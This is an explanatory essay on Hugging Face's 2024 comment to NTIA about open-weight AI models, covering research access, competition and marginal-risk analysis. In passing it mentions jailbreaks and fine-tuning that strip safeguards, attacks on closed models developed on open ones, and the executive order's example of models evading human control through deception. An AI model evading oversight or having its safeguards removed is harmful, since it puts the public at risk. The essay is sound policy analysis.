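# Hugging Face's 2024 comments to NTIA on open-weight foundation models

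## What was the US government asking, and why did Hugging Face answer?

In March 2024 Hugging Face, a US and French company that runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, sent the US government a 20-page comment on powerful AI models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, had asked the public what rules, if any, such models needed. Hugging Face answered that many of the risks exist whether or not a developer publishes its model, and that policy should therefore focus on particular uses and set guidelines for both open and closed models.

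### What it means to publish a model's weights

A large AI model is in practice a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they fill 405 gigabytes of memory, according to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Release*. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights are widely available, whether or not its developer also publishes the training data and code.

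Suppose a clinic wants a model to summarise letters about its patients. With an open-weight model, the clinic can download the weights and run them on its own machine, so the letters never leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on its own letters until it handles the local abbreviations. If the clinic instead uses a model through an application programming interface (API), it sends each letter to the provider's servers and gets a summary back, but never holds the weights. The provider can log the traffic, refuse a request, close the account or replace the model.

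The privacy that helps a clinic also helps a fraudster, because nobody can watch the fraudster's machine or cut it off. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency's report to the President after the consultation, explains why developers cannot undo a release. Every download is a complete copy, so even if Hugging Face deletes a model from its platform, people who already have the file can share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch a file from one another and no single party controls the distribution. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, then share the altered version. People get around the safeguards on API models too, as NTIA notes, but open-weight models have far fewer safeguards to begin with.

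### The order and the request

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6, he directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather public views on "dual-use" foundation models with widely available weights. The Secretary then had to report on the models' risks and benefits and on suitable policy. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

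The order's definition of the dual-use kind is narrower, and NTIA reproduces it in full. The model must generally learn by self-supervision, that is, from raw data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (for present purposes, weights) and apply across a wide range of contexts. And it must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples are:

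- substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

The definition covers models even if they have safeguards, but it excludes small models, such as one with 7 billion parameters, regardless of what they can do.

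The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, this requirement applied to general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold measures the computation used to train a model, whereas the definition is based on the model's size and abilities.

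In February 2024, NTIA requested public comment in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency wrote that small businesses and universities could build on models they could not afford to train, and that outside experts could examine these models. It also warned that, without monitoring, open-weight models might make it easier to run disinformation campaigns or produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual images of real people made with AI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, praised models that put powerful tools within reach but said "that same accessibility also poses serious risks".

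NTIA gave commenters 30 days, until 27 March. On 14 March a group of business associations asked for at least 60 more days in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), but evidently did not get them. On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, the same total given in the NTIA report.

### Hugging Face's part in the matter

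In question 7e, NTIA asked what role hosting services "(e.g. HuggingFace, GitHub, etc.)" should play in making these models more or less available, and whether such services should host models that do not meet certain safety standards. Any rule on that point would have directly affected Hugging Face.

Besides hosting models, Hugging Face writes open-source software that developers use to build and run them, including safetensors, a format for storing weights securely. It also helped lead two large open research projects. In BigScience, more than 1,000 researchers publicly built the multilingual language model BLOOM, and BigCode produced the StarCoder models for writing software. Hugging Face cites both projects in its comment as examples of good practice, without mentioning its own role in them.

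Hugging Face (2024) also has a commercial interest, because it sells enterprise plans on the same site that hosts the free downloads. When more developers publish their weights, the site has more to host and customers have more reason to pay for related services. Limits on publication would shrink that business and do much less harm to a company that sells API access to a closed model. The comment's opening paragraph describes the company but not how it earns money. This interest doesn't make the company's arguments wrong, but its account of the benefits of openness needs support from people with less at stake.

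### The document

The comment has 156 footnotes and follows NTIA's numbering. NTIA had posed eight groups of questions and a ninth that invited anything else. Hugging Face covered them unevenly:

| Question | What NTIA asked about | Hugging Face's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaning of "open" and "widely available" | pages 1–4 |
| 2 | Risks compared with closed models | pages 5–8 |
| 3 | Benefits compared with closed models | pages 8–12, without 3d on national security and human rights |
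| 4 | Other components, such as data and code | pages 12–13 |
| 5 | Safety and technical issues | pages 13–15 |
| 6 | Legal and business issues | none |
| 7 | Voluntary, domestic and international governance | pages 16–19 |
| 8 | Planning under uncertainty | pages 19–20, without 8c on better risk metrics |
| 9 | Anything else | none |

Hugging Face did not answer question 6, which is odd even though NTIA did not require anyone to answer every question. NTIA asked which licences developers most often attach to model weights, what trade-offs each involves, and whether incompatible licences make it harder to combine models. Few organisations were better placed to know than Hugging Face, the largest host of models, and NTIA's own footnotes cite one of its blog posts on AI licensing. The company discusses competition and open-source software under question 3 and gives licences one sentence under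 question 7. In an earlier comment to NTIA, on AI accountability, Hugging Face said it had no specific, actionable feedback on the questions it left out, but the 2024 comment has no such note.

The document also has no date or named authors. Hugging Face dates it to March 2024 in its public list of policy filings. According to Hugging Face's file history, Irene Solaiman, the company's head of global policy, uploaded the file to a public folder on 4 April, but this does not establish who wrote it.

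### "Open" and "widely available"

NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and Hugging Face used its answer to broaden the discussion beyond model weights. It treats the two terms as separate matters, with "open" concerning which parts of a system outsiders can see or use. The company asks NTIA to consider at least three parts: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. It wants this broader view because a model's effects depend on decisions made throughout its development and deployment. If a model discriminates against some group, for example, the cause may lie in the training data, and the weights alone may not reveal it. Hugging Face still considers weights important, because training has become so expensive that researchers outside rich companies can often study a model only if someone shares the trained version.

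"Widely available" concerns who gets access, and Hugging Face values breadth (the variety of people with access) over scale (the number of people). Breadth depends above all on whether researchers independent of the developer are included. A developer can give a small but varied group access through gating, a platform setting that lets people download a model only after they are approved or accept terms. A closed model can lack breadth even if millions of people use it through a website, because no outsider can inspect it. Hugging Face also points out that a downloadable model is of little use to someone who lacks the hardware or skill to run it.

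These ideas go back to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a paper that Hugging Face funded. Solaiman looked at generative systems released between 2018 and 2022 and replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels:

- Fully closed: outsiders get no access, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher.
- Staged: the developer releases the system in steps. OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019, in four sizes over nine months.
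- Hosted: people type in requests and see results on the developer's own service, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API: programmers can query the model from their own software and sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: people get the weights, while the developer holds back something else, such as the training data.
- Fully open: people get every component, as with BLOOM.

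As access to a model becomes more open, outside audits and research become easier, but misuse becomes harder to control. Developers can also gate access, whether the model is hosted, available through an API or downloadable. Solaiman had already observed that people allowed to download a large model may still lack the computers to run it.

Hugging Face's comment cites this paper only once, in a footnote about safeguards, but its definitions clearly draw on it. NTIA also knew the paper. Its request cited Solaiman twice and described "gradients" of openness, so Hugging Face had little need to argue that openness is a matter of degree. The argument about availability mattered more. If availability includes use through an API, then the most popular closed models are widely available too, and a policy that singles out published weights starts to look arbitrary.

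NTIA asked whether weights should count as "widely available" once they reach a certain number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. Hugging Face offered no number and no other test. It described how weights spread and the benefits of wide availability, which gives an official little help in deciding whether a rule covers a given model. NTIA's report used a simpler definition, under which weights are widely available if the developer has released them openly to the public, by download or other means.

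Breadth of access is also hard to control because nobody can recall weights once they are released. A gated release to a few hundred researchers stays limited only as long as everyone keeps the file private. The comment lists Meta's first LLaMA model and the image generator Stable Diffusion as examples of staged release, in which closed weights come out over time, but both models leaked. Solaiman records that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. LLaMA's spread online in early 2023. Solaiman is more direct about this problem than the comment, calling gating unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models but still a barrier worth having.

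The point about hardware is stronger, but the cost of hardware limits beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised processors, worth about $200,000. That price shuts out many university groups but would not stop a well-funded attacker. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could run on a personal computer, and simple chat interfaces let people with little technical skill use either kind of model, for good or bad purposes. The cost of running a model can also fall after its release, when the developer can no longer control its use.

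Other commenters started from similar premises. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, also described openness as a spectrum, quoting an earlier Hugging Face filing. It opposed restrictions on American companies' open releases and called for common standards for assessing risk. NTIA quotes GitHub, the code-hosting company, as saying that the evidence did not justify government restrictions. Scholars at Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, urged NTIA to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technologies already make possible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that leading laboratories in China had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar performance.

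## How does the comment say open weights help research, accountability and competition?

Most of Hugging Face's case for open weights is about testing. Hugging Face argues that outsiders need models they can download to find out reliably what AI models do and how they fail. It also argues that open weights help small firms compete, relying on a huge estimate of the value of open-source software. The argument about testing is much stronger, but part of it supports special access for auditors rather than publishing the weights.

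### Testing a model from outside

Some tests need more than a model's answers. To measure how much energy a model uses, a researcher has to run it on hardware they control, because an API user can't see the provider's machines or how many other requests those machines are handling. Other tests check for memorisation (the model reproduces passages of its training data), data contamination (the training data included the test questions, which inflates the score) or covert bias, such as prejudice against speakers of a dialect. These tests may use logits, the scores a model gives each possible next word, or activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Hugging Face says APIs do not consistently provide either.

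*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), which Hugging Face cites, is an example of the research that running models locally makes possible. Two of its three authors worked at Hugging Face. They tested 88 models, mostly popular ones from the company's own platform, on ten tasks. They ran each model ten times on 1,000 inputs from each dataset, while software recorded the electricity used by a rented server in Oregon. Classifying text took an average of 0.002 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 queries, generating text took 0.047, and generating images took 2.9, over 1,450 times as much as classifying text. The least efficient image model used about half a smartphone charge per image. The study also found that general-purpose models could use orders of magnitude more energy than single-task models of similar size.

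The numbers are now old, and the text-generation test produced only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per input, far less than a normal chatbot reply. The study also includes no closed commercial models. This is a general problem for Hugging Face's argument, because publishing one model's weights lets people test that model but not its closed rivals. A closed provider could publish its own energy figures, but outsiders would have to trust them.

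Open models can help people test closed ones. Developing a new test takes many trials on many variations of a system, and Hugging Face points out that this is much cheaper on a local copy. Its researchers developed tests for bias in image generators this way, in a project called *Stable Bias*, before applying them to commercial systems. Findings from open models sometimes apply to closed ones too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking an open model first, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones. Criminals can do the same, as NTIA acknowledges in its report's chapter on public safety.

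Hugging Face also distrusts results that researchers get through an API. The provider can replace the model at any time and does not always disclose what it does to a request before the model receives it. The comment's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, which automatically rewrites users' prompts. If a researcher finds fewer stereotypes in its pictures, the model may have improved, or the rewriting may be hiding the problem. Two researchers who download a model's weights can confirm that they tested the same model by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files.

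But a customer choosing a commercial service needs to know how the whole service behaves, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a similar case for black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only the outputs. Queries are easy to repeat, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Hugging Face's complaint still applies, though, because the results stay accurate only until the provider changes the service.

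### What the weights leave out

Hugging Face defines "open" broadly and does not claim that weights alone are enough. It says datasets are often the most practical thing to study to understand a model's abilities and limitations. Casper and colleagues give the example of researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

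Documentation helps auditors decide what to test. For instance, if it shows that a narrow group of people supplied the training examples, auditors know which social biases to test for. Records of the developer's own tests help outsiders avoid repeating them, and working code can save weeks of setting up a fine-tuning experiment. Hugging Face cites as an example BigCode's "governance card", which reports the project's funding, its main decisions, its handling of personal data and what it paid the people who labelled data. Releasing a whole dataset can conflict with privacy or copyright, so the comment also suggests managed access, such as a tool for searching the data.

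All this is sensible, but it is an argument for disclosure rather than for open weights. A company can document a closed model thoroughly, and many companies publish weights while saying little about their data. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter, mentioned above, says that weights alone do not allow exhaustive testing, but that most useful testing needs them.

### Access without publication

Hugging Face's remaining argument about testing is that developers' incentives may lead them to understate a model's faults, "often without explicitly setting out to do so". They might choose a flattering metric, fail to remove test questions from the training data, or report results for a different version from the one they sell. Hugging Face also wants specialists, not developers, to lead the testing of models in fields such as medicine. These are good reasons to test every model independently, but they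 support publishing weights only if outsiders can't get good enough access another way.

Two other commenters described structured access, which means giving chosen people defined kinds of access to a model instead of publishing its weights. The research organisation RAND told NTIA that this is usually done through a flexible API for researchers, small businesses or the public. Anthony Barrett, an AI risk researcher, wanted developers to start with secured or structured access and publish weights only after enough time had passed without substantial harm. NTIA quotes both in *Policy Approaches*, its report's chapter on policy options. Neither quotation rejects publication, and RAND also said that published weights can aid safety research. But the proposals raise a difficulty for Hugging Face, because publishing weights is irreversible and adds less benefit if researchers can run the same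 tests through protected access.

Hugging Face cites the paper by Casper and colleagues three times, and the paper shows that black-box testing misses a lot. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users according to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can check whether they contain any representation of the user's politics. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way than a failure to find examples. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can also learn which harmful abilities return once its safeguards are removed.

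However, the authors explain how a developer could allow all this while keeping the weights on its own servers. One option, which they call de facto white-box access, lets the auditor run any process on the model through an API without being able to copy the weights. Their table of testing techniques shows that this permits every test that full access to the weights permits. Hugging Face referred NTIA to this table without mentioning how well it supports the case for structured access.

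Casper and colleagues also propose letting auditors work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, and binding them to confidentiality as financial auditors are. They acknowledge that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure API for auditors remains an open research problem, partly because some information an auditor might request would let them reconstruct the weights.

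Hugging Face does not oppose protected access. Its comment describes research environments where people work with a full model inside an isolated virtual machine, but warns that these take a lot of computing and staff time. Hugging Face considers gated repositories more convenient. The main disagreement is over who decides who gets access. Hugging Face wants auditors with no relationship to the developer, and says that outside audits work best without the developer's involvement. An auditor who depends on a company's permission may lose it after an embarrassing finding. Publishing the weights solves this problem, but so would a law that required companies to give auditors access, or an independent body that chose the auditors.

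So far, practice has been kinder to Hugging Face than theory. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared what researchers do with each kind of model. From about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, they picked out 258 that needed the weights. They also found 137 papers that used closed models. Sorting the work into eight uses gave this result:

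| Use in research | Does it need the weights? |
|---|---|
| Further general training, compression, combining models, modifying models, testing hardware | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, examining a model's internals | Mostly, because APIs offer only limited versions |
| Prompting (giving inputs and studying outputs) | No |

Researchers who used closed models almost only prompted them. Miller and colleagues searched for papers that needed weights, so their sample can't show how common each use is. The papers all date from 2019 to 2024, so the comparison would also miss any broader access that companies have offered since. Still, their explanation for the gap is plausible. Companies could open up their APIs much further, but they have commercial secrets and revenue to protect. Miller and colleagues also confirm Hugging Face's worry about changing versions. Once a company withdraws an old model, nobody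 can repeat the experiments that relied on it.

The comment doesn't distinguish between auditing a particular product and doing general research on AI. A few vetted auditors could examine the most powerful closed models under structured access, if companies or governments arranged it. That would do little for the hundreds of academics who want to study a model's internals without asking permission. But most of the open models in the Georgetown study had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so a lot of this research doesn't require the most powerful models to be open.

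### Small firms, data and hardware

The first argument about competition is that a firm that downloads a model avoids the expense of training one and can spend the money on its own product. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, another chapter of the NTIA report, puts the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. A start-up that builds on a closed model also risks losing access to it if the provider comes to see the start-up as a competitor.

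Hugging Face expects that as training gets cheaper, the next monopolies will form around high-quality data, including what customers upload to AI services. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself can keep that data, or pool it with other firms on terms they choose. Hugging Face adds that developers have adapted open-weight models to run on a single graphics processor and even on ordinary computer processors, so firms depend less on the big cloud companies.

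It is less clear how many firms want to do this. Hugging Face cites an article by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, for the claim that lower cost and easier customisation increasingly outweigh the convenience of managed services. It says this holds "given sufficient company expertise", which will exclude many small businesses. An API may well be cheaper for a company with no engineers.

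### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Hugging Face then uses open-source software to suggest what open-weight models might be worth. It cites a demand-side value of $8.8 trillion and a supply-side value of just over $4 billion, figures that come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Hugging Face concludes that investment in open technology "pays off over 1000x" elsewhere in the economy, but this does not follow from the figures.

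*Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (Whitacre, 2024) quotes Nagle's explanation of the two numbers. The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what it would cost to rewrite the most widely used open-source packages once. The demand-side value is what it would cost if every company that uses those packages had to rewrite them for itself. The authors calculated it by multiplying the cost of each package by an estimate of how many companies use it.

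Suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. Its supply-side value is $1 million and its demand-side value is $2 billion. The ratio is 2,000 to 1, which is simply the number of companies. For many packages together, the calculation is:

ratio = sum of (cost × number of users) ÷ sum of costs

Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,120, which is the average number of companies using a package, with expensive packages counting for more. The ratio shows that many companies use popular open-source software. It is not a return on investment, because neither number measures what is needed to calculate one.

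The top number assumes that if open-source software vanished, thousands of companies would each write their own copy of the same package, so it doesn't measure money that anyone gained or saved. In practice, one company would write the package and sell it to the rest. Whitacre points out that the Harvard authors tried this assumption in an appendix and, on Whitacre's reading, got only $177 million. That figure is hard to accept as the full value either, since no company would spend billions rewriting software to sell it for $177 million. But changing one assumption moves the estimate by a factor of nearly 50,000, which is a reason for caution in quoting the larger figure.

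The bottom number estimates the labour needed to write the existing code, not what people invested. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) notes that this leaves out maintenance and non-technical work. The estimate also covers only widely used packages, while an investor in open technology would have paid for the failures too.

Even a sound estimate for software might not apply to model weights. A company that can't download a model can pay for a closed one instead of training its own, so the download is worth at most what it saves or improves over the closed model. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware for every query, while most software packages cost little to run. And volunteers can't correct one faulty number among billions the way they can correct a faulty line of code. Writing for CNAS in another comment, *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*,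 Withers (2024) said that open-weight models bring some of the benefits of open-source software, but with important distinctions.

### Who still owns the chips

Having a model's weights does not give anyone the means to train the next model. NTIA noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency expected open weights to make the market for applications more competitive but to have little effect on the market for the most advanced models. It warned that they could create a "perception of more competition" while a few companies kept most of the computing power and skilled staff. Developers of open models also see less of how people use their models, which makes it harder to improve the next version.

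Hugging Face cited a report that the data company Databricks had trained a competitive model for $10 million, and took this as a sign that high costs would not limit the best models to a few organizations. Withers, by contrast, warned that rising costs and secrecy could leave open models further behind. Both can be right, because matching an existing model can get cheaper while building a better one gets more expensive.

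Open weights can even strengthen large cloud providers. A start-up that uses an open model to avoid a company's API may still pay that company for servers. NTIA quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said the company supported Meta's Llama 2, despite its partnership with OpenAI, because offering developers a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the preferred cloud platform for AI.

The more recent evidence is patchy. Of the eight open model families that Miller and colleagues selected for popularity and performance, five came from Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, and a sixth was OpenAI's GPT-2. They deliberately included several countries, so the selection doesn't measure market share, but it suggests how much popular open models have depended on rich companies. A wider range of organisations used open models. Nearly 90 percent of the papers that needed weights had authors at academic institutions,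 about half had authors at companies, and 38 percent came from Chinese organisations.

The hardware part of the argument has held up. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the $8.8 trillion estimate on a personal blog, and by November 2026 was writing there about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. With 27 billion parameters, the model meets the size condition in Biden's order. The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and this worries some Americans who otherwise favour openness. *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, credits open models with keeping AI competitive but warns that greater reliance on Chinese ones could harm American competitiveness and national security.

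## How does the comment compare the risks of open and closed models?

Hugging Face argues that most risks of open-weight models resemble those of other software, and that closed models often carry the same risks. It calls non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) "the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new foundation models, partly because openness affects that risk. This comparison works fairly well for ordinary crimes such as fraud, but it is much less informative about biological weapons, which Hugging Face hardly mentions.

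### What publishing the weights adds

Fraudsters wrote scam emails before AI existed, and they can now write them with a closed chatbot. If an open-weight model can write them too, that alone doesn't show that publishing it did any harm. Marginal risk is the additional risk created by making the weights public.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to answer it. One of the 25 authors, Yacine Jernite, worked at Hugging Face. Their framework has six steps:

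1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

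Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that those six studies couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make them wrong. They then analysed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from NCII and few plausible defences against it.

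The February 2024 conclusion about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The framework also doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide cumulative risk, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available. Each release looks harmless by comparison, but after ten of them the attacker's chances are ten points higher. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore tells developers to review the cumulative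 trend as well as each release. NTIA gave a similar warning in 2024, that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one.

Hugging Face cites Kapoor and colleagues in a single footnote, to support the claim that people should weigh AI risks against those of non-AI systems. The comment makes a series of comparisons but doesn't apply the six steps to any threat. For example, Hugging Face says a closed model can do more damage than an open one simply because more people use it, and that rapid commercial releases can disrupt fields such as education before people have time to adapt.

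Its voice-cloning example is less convincing. Hugging Face says hosted voice models can be just as harmful as open ones, "with little recourse", and cites the fake recording of President Biden that discouraged people from voting in January 2024. Someone made that recording with a closed model, but the company behind the model banned the account blamed for it, according to the headline in Hugging Face's footnote. The ban came too late to stop the calls, but a developer who had published the model's weights couldn't have banned anyone from using it.

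### Hugging Face's own test

The closest thing to a method in the comment is a pair of lists. Hugging Face first says that any model, open or closed, makes risks worse under these conditions:

- it introduces a new line of attack
- it makes an attack cheaper, by generating or distributing material
- the attackers can't build a tailored model of their own

It then gives "additional conditions" under which open-weight models can be riskier than APIs:

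- the misuse needs fine-tuning that the API doesn't offer
- software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful
- the API's safeguards resist basic evasion, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals)

Open weights are riskier than an API when harmful output is easy to recognise, because an API provider can block that output, while someone running the model at home can leave the filter out. If the provider can't spot the misuse, or if users easily get past its safeguards, the API offers little extra protection.

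Hugging Face doesn't state whether all the conditions in each list must hold. The phrase "additional conditions are met" suggests that all three in the second list must. But Hugging Face writes "when", not "only when", so other cases remain possible.

Requiring all three would give the wrong answer in some cases. If a misuse needs fine-tuning that no API offers, API users can't do it, however good or bad the API's filters are. If a misuse needs no fine-tuning but the API reliably blocks it, open weights are again worse, because people who download the model can avoid the block. A better rule is that open weights add risk if the misuse needs fine-tuning that no API offers, or if the API can recognise the misuse and withstand evasion. The first list has a similar problem, since a model that makes an old attack cheaper can increase risk without enabling a new attack.

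### Phishing

Phishing is a case where the test works, though Hugging Face doesn't use it as an example. A phishing email might imitate a bank's reminder about an unpaid bill. A filter that reads the text can't reliably tell whether the sender is the bank, and current models can write such an email without fine-tuning, so a closed API is not much safer than an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues add that existing email filters look for phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

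NTIA was more worried. It thought help with phishing and other forms of deception might be the most significant near-term advantage that open weights gave cyberattackers, although it called the overall marginal risk in cybersecurity unclear. Hugging Face's test also doesn't account for an API provider's ability to see a customer's whole pattern of use. A new account that generates 10,000 similar payment reminders looks suspicious even if each reminder looks innocent, but nobody can see that pattern when a fraudster runs the model on their own computer. So open weights probably add something to the risk of phishing, but much less than they add to the risk of NCII.

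### Sexual images of real people

People often fine-tune an image model on photographs of a particular person to make convincing images of them. Closed image services can refuse to do this fine-tuning, and software can recognise sexual images of identifiable people more easily than fraudulent emails. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) therefore meets the first two of the conditions that make open weights riskier.

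It doesn't always meet the third condition. In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the internet, and NTIA notes that their makers used a closed model. Hugging Face cites the same incident as an example of people evading safeguards. If all three conditions had to hold, failing the third would count against treating open weights as worse for NCII, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's own ranking of the risk.

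Hugging Face nevertheless says that openness helps reduce the problem. Outsiders can examine the training data to learn what makes a model good at producing such images, and developers can then leave that material out. For example, NTIA notes that the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out to include documented child sexual abuse material. Finding such material requires access to the training data rather than to the weights. It can make the next model safer, but it does not affect copies of the old one.

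NTIA concluded that open models increase the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, compared with closed models and older technology. Making a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and skill with photo-editing software. With an open model, someone needs only a set of pictures for fine-tuning and can then produce unlimited images. NTIA feared that the volume would overwhelm police and content moderators on online platforms.

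*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times in about two years. These were usually small add-ons that adapt an existing model to depict one person, and some makers reported using as few as 20 pictures to make one. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 such models, 96 percent depicted women.

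The researchers didn't generate any images, and they couldn't count how many of the downloads led to NCII. Many makers may have avoided sexual labels to stay within the site's rules, while others may have wanted only harmless pictures. Still, the study strongly supports NTIA's finding. It also weakens one of Hugging Face's proposed defences, limiting access to datasets for harmful fine-tuning, because twenty ordinary photographs of a person can be enough and no one can restrict access to those.

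Labels on AI images also help less with open models. A closed service can mark each image as AI-made, but Tse and colleagues point out that people running a model themselves can avoid or remove the marks. That makes fakes harder for other websites to catch.

Hugging Face and NTIA agree that the image models causing this harm were far too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, while the executive order's definition starts at tens of billions. A rule that covered only dual-use models would therefore have missed the risk that Hugging Face considered most pressing.

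### States that could build their own

Hugging Face told NTIA that open-weight models are "unnecessary for state actor threats", because states that want to use foundation models would probably prefer to build their own. OpenAI (2024) gave a counterexample in its comment to the same consultation. It had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it could not have disrupted these operations if it had released the weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware.

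This undermines Hugging Face's prediction, since these groups used a foreign company's product when they could supposedly have built their own. It's unclear how much the disruption achieved, because OpenAI didn't say in its comment whether the groups moved to another model. OpenAI also told NTIA that its most capable models at the time were not especially risky. It sold API access, so like Hugging Face it had a commercial interest in the answer. NTIA drew a different lesson from the case and suggested that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones are available.

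Later developments support Hugging Face's argument in the case of China, whose companies now publish strong models. But most states have no such industry, and a model they can download for free could matter to them. Even the best open models may still not be the most useful ones to an attacker. In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyberattack tasks than the most recent leading models. A state that wants the strongest help with hacking therefore still has a reason to use a closed model, whose provider might notice the misuse.

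### Biological weapons

The executive order listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first among its examples of serious risks. Hugging Face mentions biosecurity once, citing work on protein design as evidence that openness and security can support each other. Elsewhere it names nuclear devices as a high-risk topic that training data might cover. It does not discuss whether open weights could help someone make a biological weapon.

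This is partly excusable given the evidence at the time. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could find on the internet. It added that obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work might be harder than finding the information. But it warned that future models might be different.

Hugging Face's own test, which compares open models with closed ones, is reassuring only while neither kind is much use to an attacker. A small terrorist group can't train an advanced model, and an API provider can block many dangerous biology requests. Once a model is good enough to give real help, publishing its weights removes that block, so the same test gives a reason for concern.

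OpenAI tested this risk before publishing its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

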